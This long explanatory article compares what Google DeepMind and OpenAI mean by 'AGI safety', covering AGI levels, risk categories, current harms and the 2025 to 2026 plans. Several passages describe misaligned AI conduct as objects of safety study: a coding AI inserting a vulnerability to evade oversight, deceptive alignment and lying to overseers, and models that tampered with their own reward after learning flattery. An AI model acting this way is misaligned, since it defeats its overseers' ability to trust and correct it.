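# What frontier AI developers mean by "AGI safety"

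## What "AGI", "safety" and "current harms" mean

AGI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI) or systems that come close to it. AGI, loosely defined, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train today's most capable AI models. Two of them, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, say they work on AGI safety. Other developers describe similar work under other names.

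Two companies can both promise AGI safety and mean different things. One might mean that none of its future systems will cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. The other might mean that it will keep doing for stronger models what it already does for its chatbot, with more testing because more could go wrong. A reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether either promise covers a chatbot that gives a lonely teenager bad advice. Some of the ambiguity comes from "AGI", since developers set different thresholds for it, but more comes from "safety", because people who use the word seldom say how large a harm must be to count.

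### Where the bar for AGI stands

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, AGI must act largely independently and do better than people, not just as well, at most work that somebody would pay for.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They liked that OpenAI's definition concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, but objected to its reliance on economic value for two reasons. Some tasks that take intelligence, such as making art or reading another person's feelings, have no well-defined economic value. The definition also seems to require that someone put the system to work, so a machine able to do most jobs might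 not count as AGI merely because the law barred it from doing them.

They propose a scale with two dimensions, performance (how well a system does a task, compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it does that well). The table shows the levels for general systems above Level 0, which is for tools without AI. The last column lists the risks the group expects around each level.

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks | Risks expected there |
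|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Misuse by people; botched tasks |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Misuse by people; botched tasks |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Economic disruption and lost jobs |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators |
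| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Extreme risks; military advantage for the first nation to get there |

The percentiles compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. For a task in written English, only adults who are literate and fluent in English count. A system has to reach the percentile on most tasks, not all. In September 2023 the group rated ChatGPT at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", because it wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2 but did most other tasks at a lower level. On this scale, a weak form of AGI already existed then, which is not how most people use the term.

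Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold for AGI at Level 4 (the 99th percentile) and think Level 2 (the median) best fits many of the other definitions. One developer could therefore announce AGI while another judged the same model to be two levels short of it.

The definitions also treat autonomy differently, which may matter more for safety than the percentiles do. OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. The DeepMind group rates it on a separate scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, because a developer can build an AGI and still choose to let it act only as a tool or a consultant. For a tool, the group lists risks such as over-reliance and lost skills. It lists misalignment and concentration of power only for a fully autonomous agent. OpenAI's definition of AGI, unlike the DeepMind group's, therefore includes a precondition of the most feared risks.

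Neither definition has an agreed test. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark or specify what share of tasks a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the scale for distinguishing only "narrow" from "general" systems, and propose five degrees of breadth instead. OpenAI later drew up a five-tier scale that includes AI that does the work of an organisation, a tier that Fortune (2024) could not find on DeepMind's scale.

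Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare systems with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Another group at Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would test systems on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, against a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. In chemistry, that sample would be easier to outperform than skilled chemists. They also concede that there is still "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI.

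### How "AGI safety" got its meaning

The term AGI dates to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in an article on military technologies. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Concern about the safety of such systems developed under the name "AI safety". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) write in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that discussion of AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at most mental tasks) shaped that field from the mid-2000s. The field's aim was to keep hypothetical powerful machines under control and beneficial. After AI came into wide use, some people broadened "AI safety" to cover nearly every harm that AI can do.

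A good record of the narrower field is a survey by three researchers at the Australian National University, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They define an AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Why study the safety of something that doesn't exist? Their practical answer is that a city may put up earthquake-proof buildings even if an earthquake is unlikely. (They add that the question is interesting in its own right.)

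They collected the problems that kept coming up in the research agendas of the day. Value specification is the problem of getting an AGI to work towards the right goals, and reliability is the problem of making it keep to them. Corrigibility is whether the system will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design. Safe learning means the system makes no fatal mistakes while it is still learning, and intelligibility means people can understand its decisions. The other problems are security against adversaries and the legal, economic, political and military consequences for society.

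Most of that list concerns a machine that does something its makers didn't want. It has no headings for bias or privacy. It does include societal consequences, but Everitt and colleagues found only one agenda, the Future of Life Institute's, broad enough to cover them. They also included harms short of the end of the world, expecting that AGI could cause "substantial problems" through social manipulation or new kinds of warfare even without any runaway growth in its intelligence. Some of the agendas, including ones from OpenAI and DeepMind, restated the lofty problems as concrete ones for ordinary machine learning, so the line between AGI safety and the safety of existing systems was already blurry in 2018.

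Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, stated the concern behind technical AGI safety research more sharply in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020): people might build autonomous agents much more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with ours. He later designed a course called "AGI Safety Fundamentals". His argument is that we will build AIs more intelligent than we are, that they will act autonomously towards large-scale goals, that those goals will probably conflict with humanity's, and that the AIs will then gain power over our future. Ngo called this the "second species" argument, since humanity might end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth. He thought it plausible, but admitted that he had only sketched many of the supporting arguments.

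Ngo replaced "AI safety" with "AGI safety" in his title after a reader pointed out that "AI safety" properly includes things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which was not his subject. When someone remarked that the new name still didn't say how large a harm he meant, the reply was that hardly anyone talked about medium-sized risks from AGI. That may have been true in 2020 among the people who read such posts, but it is a shaky assumption about the public.

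In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, Ngo defined AGI as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. But his safety argument depends on AI being autonomous and much more intelligent than humans, and his definition requires neither. So "AGI safety" in this tradition is largely about agents far more capable than the definition of AGI requires.

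### Words for risk

Developers use a few terms to classify the dangers of AI. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, divides them into misuse, misalignment and structural risk, and credits earlier work by Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intent, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand personalised scam letters. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend. For example, an AI more capable than its operators might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. Structural risk arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one of them could have prevented the harm by acting differently. For example, clerks across an industry might lose their jobs because every firm replaces them with AI in response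 to its rivals doing the same.

Two more terms describe how large a harm could be. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, for example a terrorist group releasing a deadly pathogen it could not have made without AI. Developers set the threshold in different places, and Google DeepMind prefers the term "severe harm", meaning an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Existential risk is the extreme case. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers the destruction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a world in which everybody survives but AI systems permanently hold all the power.

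Any term for the cause of a harm can be paired with any term for its size. Misuse, for example, can cost one pensioner her savings or start an epidemic, so a company that says only that it works on "misuse" has not specified how much harm it has in mind.

### The usual list of current harms

Current harms are harms that AI systems already cause. The best-known list also comes from DeepMind, where Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from many such lists, took this one as its starting point, partly because it and its companion papers were among the most cited. A later DeepMind paper, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, revised the scheme for systems that also produce images, sound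 and video. Between them the two papers give the harms that come up again and again in this debate:

- bias: a model writes as if every family had a father, a mother and a child, or works worse in some languages
- toxicity: it produces hateful or offensive language
- misinformation: it gives false medical or legal advice, and somebody acts on it
- loss of privacy: it reveals personal data that were in its training text
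- over-reliance: users take a human-sounding system for more capable than it is and lean on it unsafely
- economic harm: automation makes some jobs worse and undercuts writers and artists
- environmental harm: training and running large models takes a great deal of energy

The 2021 paper also has a chapter on malicious uses, including personalised fraud and computer code for viruses or weapon systems. Some of these are more severe than the term "current harms" usually suggests.

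What counts as "current" changes over time. In work finished in the summer of 2021, Weidinger and colleagues marked each of the 21 risks as either observed or anticipated, so their list was not limited to harms that had already occurred. They left out superintelligence and anything that depended on capabilities several years away, but some of those capabilities have presumably arrived since.

The 2023 paper has "safety evaluation" in its title, and the harms to evaluate include stereotypes and misinformation. Researchers at one company have thus used "safety" for harms of this kind, while their colleagues used "AGI safety" for something much larger.

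### Three distinctions that people run together

Arguments about AGI safety tend to set people who care about present harms against people who care about the end of the world. Li and colleagues describe "a widening divide" between people who stress "existential" risks and people who stress "existing" ones. "Existential" describes a risk's size and "existing" describes its timing, so a risk can be both. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that researchers in the field also tend to combine size and timing, describing their goal as preventing catastrophic risks from future systems. A speaker could restrict "safety" to catastrophic risks without restricting it to future systems, or the reverse.

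The size of a harm is separate from when it occurs, and a system already on sale can do large harm. It can do so in a single event, such as by helping a criminal carry out a cyberattack on a hospital network, or through smaller harms that accumulate. A false answer from a chatbot may mislead only one user, but Weidinger and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that misinformation can also reduce public trust in shared sources, depending on how people use the system and whether institutions such as fact-checkers exist to correct it. Li and colleagues similarly argue that existing harms can build up into worse ones, for instance to democracy and the environment.

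This is so far more an argument than a measurement. Li and colleagues studied 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and the databases they drew on record single events, so slow damage hardly shows up in them. Nor is every entry a proven injury: where a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, the researchers coded the worst case they could imagine. (In one incident a chatbot talked its user into having a dog put down, and they assumed that this was the wrong decision.)

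The reverse combination, small harms from an AGI, gets less attention. A system that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults could still leak one patient's medical record or give one client bad tax advice. Whether preventing such harms counts as "AGI safety" depends on whether the speaker's definition includes the size of the harm, as Ngo's did and Everitt and colleagues' mostly did not.

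The remaining distinction is between accident and intent. Lin and colleagues want to reserve "AI safety" for unintended harm and to call protection against deliberate attackers "AI security". Under these definitions, a model that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is a safety problem, while an attacker who tricks a model into writing malicious code is a security problem. Common usage doesn't follow this distinction. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use under safety. Current harms also include deliberate ones, although people often imagine them as accidents. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was a prevalent cause of the incidents they studied, and that most of those incidents hurt someone other than the person using the system.

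Intent here means human intent, so an AI that deceives its operators in pursuit of a goal nobody wanted it to have falls under "accident", even though the word is a poor fit for deliberate deception. Structural risk fits neither category. The firms that replaced their clerks, for example, acted on purpose but weren't trying to ruin the clerks.

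## Google DeepMind: AGI safety as the prevention of severe harm

In April 2025, thirty Google DeepMind researchers published the company's plan for AGI safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) restrict the subject to severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They argue that severe harm calls for a different method because it would be too dangerous to let it happen first and learn from it, but they don't claim that smaller harms matter less.

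### Why precaution has to come before evidence

Shah and colleagues begin by warning against caution, because nobody can forecast a new technology's effects very well, and rules that come too early may lose benefits without preventing much harm. They cite the deregulation of airlines, which brought significant economic gains and did not make flying more dangerous. For many risks, they therefore recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A developer releases the technology in progressively wider stages and watches for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults). When a problem appears, the developer designs a measure to address it. Some precautions come first, but most of the progress in safety comes from finding and fixing problems in this way.

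Fixing problems after they appear only works if people can live with the first few failures. When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, the company can apologise and correct it for the next customer. If the first failure is an engineered pandemic, the harm is far too great to accept as a way of learning. Developers have to rule out harm of that kind in advance, with whatever evidence they can get. The paper's precedent is the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this by detonating one, so they had to settle the question by theoretical analysis.

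This argument depends on two claims, that AI could one day cause an incident of that size and that even one would be too many. It doesn't depend on severe harm being likely, or on its being more important than fraud or discrimination. Nor does it depend on AGI arriving soon, although the group finds it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030 and wants safeguards that developers can add to present training methods at short notice. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to want some people working on disasters that haven't occurred, with tools other than incident reports. They could still disagree about whether this work needs its own field, and some critics think it doesn't.

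### The evidence dilemma

Precaution also has drawbacks. Research on a future problem may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary, and safeguards based on weaker evidence are more likely to backfire. But if the potential harm is severe, waiting for conclusive evidence might mean waiting until the disaster happens. Shah and colleagues call this tradeoff the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the first International AI Safety Report.

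Google DeepMind works now on severe risks if the necessary capability could plausibly come from foreseeable improvements to the current kind of AI. It defers risks that would require improvements nobody can yet foresee, because a safeguard is much easier to design once researchers know what they are guarding against, and because the worry may have turned out to be unfounded by then.

Leaving things for later is only safe if dangerous capabilities don't arrive by surprise. The plan therefore depends on what the group calls approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast under this assumption. The group finds it plausible that AI will automate AI research and start a feedback loop, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice a problem and react. Safety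 researchers would then have to hand more of their work to AI to keep up. The argument is probably weakest on speed, because people can see a danger coming and still not be ready for it.

In practice, precaution still involves observation. For misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend testing whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through acquiring a biological agent, and adding heavier safeguards only if it does. DeepMind does this under its Frontier Safety Framework. The developer still observes before it mitigates, but it looks for dangerous capabilities in tests rather than waiting for casualties.

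The paper's passages on precaution are also in some tension with its chapter on AGI's benefits. That chapter says that decisions to forgo those benefits "require significant evidence and careful consideration", and it calls for a cost-benefit analysis wherever safeguards would limit them. The passages on precaution alone suggest a lower bar for forgoing benefits. The two positions are compatible if the tests supply the evidence in time.

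### Between a car crash and extinction

Shah and colleagues deliberately don't specify how large a harm must be to count as severe. They exclude harms that happen regularly. A self-driving car crash doesn't count, for example, because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen all the time. Existential risks clearly do count. Whether a harm between these extremes is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide", they write. They leave that to society, based on how much risk it will tolerate and what it considers a harm.

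The group deserves credit for not wanting one company to set the world's tolerance for risk. But society, unlike a parliament or a regulator, has no procedure for deciding which harms are severe, and a developer has to decide in the meantime what to test for. Two readers could accept the definition and still disagree about whether severe harm includes a cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a week or an outbreak that killed ten thousand people.

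The rule about regular harms also has an odd consequence, because it concerns how often a harm occurs and not how large it is. Read literally, it implies that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would stop being severe if they happened every month. The group presumably means only that society already has ways of coping with familiar harms, so AI versions of them need no new method. Even on that reading, the definition does not easily cover damage that builds up from many small cases, because it treats severe harm as an incident.

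Different severe harms require different abilities, so there is no single capability level at which the danger begins. As an illustration, Google DeepMind uses "Exceptional AGI", which is Level 4 (the 99th percentile of skilled adults) on the scale by Morris and colleagues. Researchers should plan for systems at this level before anyone builds one.

### Four risk areas, two of them in scope

Shah and colleagues sort the ways in which AI can do harm into four areas:

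- Misuse: a user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm, but the system did not know that it would.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and a change to just one of them would not have prevented it.

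The areas can overlap, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that they cover everything. They group harms by the safeguards they call for rather than by the kind of damage, so the main question is who, if anyone, has bad intent. Loss of human control over AI, for example, has no area of its own. It is misuse if a person deliberately releases an AI from human control, misalignment if the AI escapes control by itself, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over their decisions until they can't take them back.

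The four areas apply to AI in general, "rather than being specific to severe harms or to AGI". A simple chatbot can make mistakes, and a petty criminal can misuse it. DeepMind therefore distinguishes AGI safety by the severity of the harm and the capability of the system involved, not by the type of harm.

The group uses the word "knowingly" very broadly in its definition of misalignment. A system "knows" why it produced a harmful output if the reason lies within the system or its training, where researchers could in principle find it. The system needn't be able to put the reason into words, just as a person can't describe an unconscious bias. If the system produced the output because nobody gave it the relevant facts, the output is a mistake. The paper's example is an AI that jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

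Of its four areas, the group works on only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because it thinks they will rarely be severe. Ordinary safety engineering works well where there is no adversary, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The two exceptions are that an AI doing novel research might invent something terrible without realising it, and that armed forces might deploy AI despite the danger because their rivals do. One of the group's suggestions is to keep AI out of situations with such extreme stakes, just as American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that it should be kept out of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

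Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for a different reason. They argue that each needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution, and that an AI developer is badly placed to supply one. Their examples include artificial companions that crowd out real relationships, growing inequality, dictatorships that AI surveillance makes permanent, and a gradual loss of human control. They say these may or may not count as severe harm, though a permanent worldwide dictatorship surely would on almost any threshold. The group's stated purpose is to prevent severe harm, but its programme covers only the part that it thinks technical work at a developer can address. It acknowledges this limit, calling governance, which it also leaves out, "equally if not more important".

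### What the group leaves for later

The answer to the evidence dilemma also excludes some risks within misuse and misalignment, including goal drift. A system might reason or learn so powerfully while in use that it revised its basic concepts, and its goals might change with them. Good behaviour in training would then guarantee very little. Shah and colleagues deferred this risk because models in early 2025 seemed much too weak at learning during use. They cited a 2020 forecast that this skill would lag for a long time, ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and limits in how current models process information. Because this assessment could become outdated, they ask researchers to keep measuring the skill so that they notice when the risk becomes plausible.

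The group also covers a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a somewhat wrong goal in training. The error shows only in a new situation, and it doesn't come from the system rethinking anything.

The group also leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. It thinks its methods can cope with systems moderately more capable than their overseers, but superintelligence would probably have abilities that nobody has thought of, so nobody can design safeguards against them in advance. For that stage, the group proposes bootstrapping, in which already aligned AI systems align their successors. Containing a misaligned AI wouldn't be enough for this, since it might sabotage research that humans find hard to check.

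DeepMind's use of "AGI safety" differs considerably from the older one. Ngo's "second species" argument was about agents much more intelligent than humans. DeepMind uses the term for work on systems well below that level, and hopes to extend this work step by step to such agents.

### Five cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to specific cases. Four of the cases below follow examples in the paper. The hiring tool is modelled on the paper's example of biased lending.

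| Case | Risk area | Severe? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misjudges a wet road and crashes | Mistake | No | No |
| A hiring tool marks down applicants from a minority | Misalignment | No | No |
| An AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair | Mistake | Usually not | No |
| A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | Misuse | If the damage is large enough | Yes |
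| A model gives its overseers answers that it knows to be false | Misalignment | Depends on what follows | Yes |

Shah and colleagues list statistical bias as an example of misalignment, citing systems that rejected a disproportionate number of loan applications from minority groups. They use a broad notion of knowledge, under which a model knows about the harm if some part of it changes an applicant's score because of the applicant's protected status, though few people would say that such a system knows anything. A biased hiring tool therefore has the same general kind of fault, misalignment, as an AI that plots against its makers. It falls outside the scope because discrimination of this sort happens regularly. The group also thinks misalignment is easier to spot and correct in a system that isn't pursuing a long-term goal.

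But if half the employers in a country used the same tool, the total harm could be enormous even though no single incident was severe. Harm spread over many years and many firms begins to look structural, so it would probably still be out of scope, but for that reason instead.

Whether the power line outage counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends on what information the system had. If nobody had told it that the line needed maintenance, overloading the line was a mistake. If that information was in its data and its training had rewarded it for delivering power regardless, the same outage would be misalignment. A long national blackout in winter might well be severe, but if it began with a mistake, the group would still treat it as outside the programme and leave it to safety engineers.

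An attack on infrastructure is clearly misuse, but whether it is severe depends on a threshold that the group did not specify. Before any attack happens, a developer has to assess whether its model could help someone carry out a large one.

The false answers are in scope for a different reason. A lie to an overseer can take away the means of preventing something worse, even if it doesn't significantly harm humanity in itself. In one scenario in the paper, a coding AI has learned to get its changes deployed, which isn't quite the same as learning to write good code. As its developers come to trust it, they check its work less, and it slips in a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without oversight. Shah and colleagues call the general pattern deceptive alignment: a system has a long-term goal that it knows its makers don't share, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it.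 This risk concerns them most. They had examples of systems learning unintended goals, but had not yet seen this lead to long-term ones.

### Does it matter what AGI means?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, objected to the paper's central term, telling TechCrunch that the concept of AGI is too loose to evaluate rigorously as science (Fortune, 2025). A Google spokesperson replied to Fortune that the approach "can apply to more than one definition of AGI" and that a strict definition "is not central to our argument". The spokesperson said the company's risk assessment prioritizes foreseeable long-term capabilities.

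This reply is a good defence of the case for precaution. That argument still works without the term "AGI" because it is about incidents too large to learn from. The tests don't depend on the term either, since researchers can measure whether a model finds software vulnerabilities without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to claims about AGI itself. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, that AGI "could be here within the coming years". A sceptic can't check that claim without a threshold and a test. The post sets the threshold at AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while the paper's plan is for AI at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The scale behind that percentile did not include a benchmark.

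Google's reply is still partly vague, because "severe harm" has no threshold either. Shah and colleagues encounter this problem when they discuss testing whether a model's help with building a bioweapon "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm. A precise test is possible only after someone decides how much of an increase is meaningful and which weapons count. The definition leaves these choices open, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that making them takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling".

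### Where current harms go

DeepMind also works on current harms, but it mostly doesn't call that work AGI safety. In the paper's first footnote, Shah and colleagues say they cover only severe risks "even though other risks are also important". They reason that the other risks can mostly be handled by observing problems and mitigating them as they arise. In the blog post, Dragan and colleagues write that AGI safety "complements" the company's wider responsibility and safety work, which includes work on harmful content, bias and transparency.

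The company's committees are divided in roughly the same way. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles. Dragan and colleagues say the two councils work closely together. "Safety" at DeepMind therefore includes bias, which "AGI safety" mostly excludes. Readers of the blog post alone could easily miss this distinction, because the post also says that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented", without saying how large the harm must be.

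In research, present-day harms are harder to separate from severe ones. Dragan and colleagues write that insight into present-day harms "continues to enhance our understanding of longer-term severe harms". Their example is that people already use generative AI to spread inaccurate information, and a more advanced system might influence public beliefs much more strongly. Similarly, Shah and colleagues write that most publicly known misuse so far has involved manipulating information, for example through deepfakes that improve a candidate's image or impersonation in scam calls, and they list persuasion among the severe misuse risks.

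The best evidence for such a link comes from an experiment that Shah and colleagues use to illustrate misalignment. Researchers trained models in settings that rewarded minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change how they earned rewards, which nobody had taught them to do. Flattery is usually a minor fault in chatbots, but a model that rewrites its own reward is much closer to what AGI safety researchers fear. The experiment suggests that a developer who ignored the minor fault would miss evidence about the serious one. It also eases the evidence dilemma a little, because researchers may be able to observe some of what contributes to severe harm early, even if nobody can safely observe the harm itself.

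### Hassabis's essay of July 2026 and later statements

Fifteen months after the paper, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on how governments and companies should handle the most advanced models. He calls AGI "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and expects it within a few years. His "all" is stricter than the "most" in the company's blog post.

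His main proposal is an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates itself under federal supervision. Developers would submit their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* lists what the reviewers would test: cybersecurity, biological threats and "agentic" risks such as attempts to get round safety guardrails. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* adds deceptive behaviour. In DeepMind's 2025 terms, these are misuse and misalignment risks. Hassabis also raises new economic models and the question of human purpose in a world of plenty, but he wants society as a whole to deliberate on those. Shah and colleagues treated structural risks in roughly the same way.

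The scope is therefore much the same, but some of the risks it covers are now closer. In 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. Business Standard reports that by July 2026 Hassabis was warning that frontier models already pose cybersecurity risks, and that nuclear and biological threats could follow. He didn't claim that the cyber risks had reached the level of severe harm, but his case for urgency now included the misuse of models already on the market.

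Self-improving AI has also moved closer. The 2025 plan covered AI that does research much as humans do, but deferred the risks of AI that edits its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Business Today's *‘We're entering a new age’* quotes Hassabis as wanting safeguards to control "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems" and deal with "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time". Those issues sound a lot like the risks the 2025 group deferred. The group had assumed that safety research would keep pace with capabilities, but Hassabis writes that commercial and geopolitical competition is running ahead of the field's understanding of the risks. If he is right, deferring risks is less safe than it looked in 2025. His proposed body could at least provide more time to address them, since it would have the power to coordinate an industry-wide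 slowdown if the dangers mounted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Some critics thought that Hassabis had not been explicit enough about those dangers. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi complains that Hassabis never names the worst outcomes, so a reader could think he was talking about jobs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, was glad that Hassabis acknowledged that "experts disagree", but annoyed that he glossed over what they disagree about, which is whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. The complaint is fair when Hassabis's remarks are compared with the 2025 paper, which gives existential risk as a clear example of severe harm.

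A dispute covered in the same blog post exposes a gap in the definitions. Alex Turner, a core contributor to the 2025 paper, resigned from Google. By his account, as thezvi summarises it, he had tried and failed to stop the company from letting the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything, including autonomous weapons. Under the 2025 definitions, harm counts as misuse or misalignment only if it goes against the developer's intent. If a developer has agreed to a use and the system performs as ordered, the resulting harm is neither of these, nor is it a mistake, even if many people die. The group warned that its four areas aren't exhaustive, but this is a large omission.

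In September 2026 DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, another outlet for such questions (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute publishes researchers' essays about a world with AGI and says they should not be read as Google's official view. In one essay, Shah and Dragan argue for keeping AI systems' written reasoning open to inspection so that overseers can look for scheming. This continues the 2025 work on misalignment. Another essay treats economic disruption, a structural risk in the earlier terminology, as a matter of economic policy and evaluates eleven policies for addressing it.

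*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* raises a harder problem for the scope of the 2025 plan. In this essay, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as many agents that can collectively do more than any one model. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of a single AI system, which overseers can assess by examining that system. If AGI does arrive as many agents, more of the danger will come from how they interact. Harm that no single agent's alignment could have prevented is structural by definition, so a good part of the severe harm from AGI would fall outside the 2025 plan. Shah and colleagues did foresee a version of this problem for misuse. Dangerous capabilities might come from combining several components that are each easy to copy, and a bad actor could then rebuild any component that had safeguards on it.

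## OpenAI: AGI safety as a continuation of the safety of present systems

OpenAI treats AGI safety as the same work it already does on its products, applied to stronger systems. This is a change from 2018, when it described AGI as a milestone that one project would reach first. By 2025 it was describing the first AGI as one system in a long series, and it included both email scams and the loss of human control in a short list of failures.

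### The Charter's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI committed itself to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research. It worried that a race between developers late in AGI's development might leave no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

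This promise only makes sense if AGI is a threshold. Someone must be able to tell that a project is two years from success, and those two years must matter more than the ones before. If AI instead improves gradually, no rival is ever about to win, and it is hard to say what would trigger the promise.

The Charter hardly mentions harm from existing systems. OpenAI expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI, but it mentioned this while explaining why it had to stay at the cutting edge of capabilities. It also committed to avoiding enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Few would describe the harm a biased hiring tool does to people as harm to humanity, so the Charter's concern is closer to DeepMind's severe harm than to the usual list of current harms.

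### Gradual release as a precaution

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI repeated the Charter's concerns about AGI and added a method for reducing the risks. It said it would operate "as if these risks are existential", although some people in the field thought they were fictitious. It warned that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, could do grievous harm to the world. OpenAI planned to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, so that developers would not have only "one shot to get it right". This would also give governments and the public time to write rules and debate issues such as bias and job losses while the stakes were still low.

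OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment, and already had some evidence for it. It had opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. If experts predict the wrong misuses, more study before release may only produce defences against those misuses.

In 2023, though, OpenAI still saw gradual release as a precaution against sudden, dramatic change. It already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which is close to what it would say two years later. But it also thought an AGI able to speed up its own progress could change the world surprisingly quickly, and it expected the final stages to go fast even if the transition began slowly. It said it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that developers would probably need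 to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. It also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The harms it had in mind included accelerating an unsafe race.

### The argument from continuity

*How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, is the fullest account of OpenAI's present view. It defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This definition doesn't specify how large a harm must be or when it must occur, so it covers everything from a hateful reply to the end of humanity.

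The argument for treating AGI safety as part of this practice depends on how AGI will arrive. OpenAI writes that it used to imagine a moment when AI would leap from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, experience with weak systems would teach developers little, because nothing before the leap would resemble what follows. They could only rehearse, by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous.

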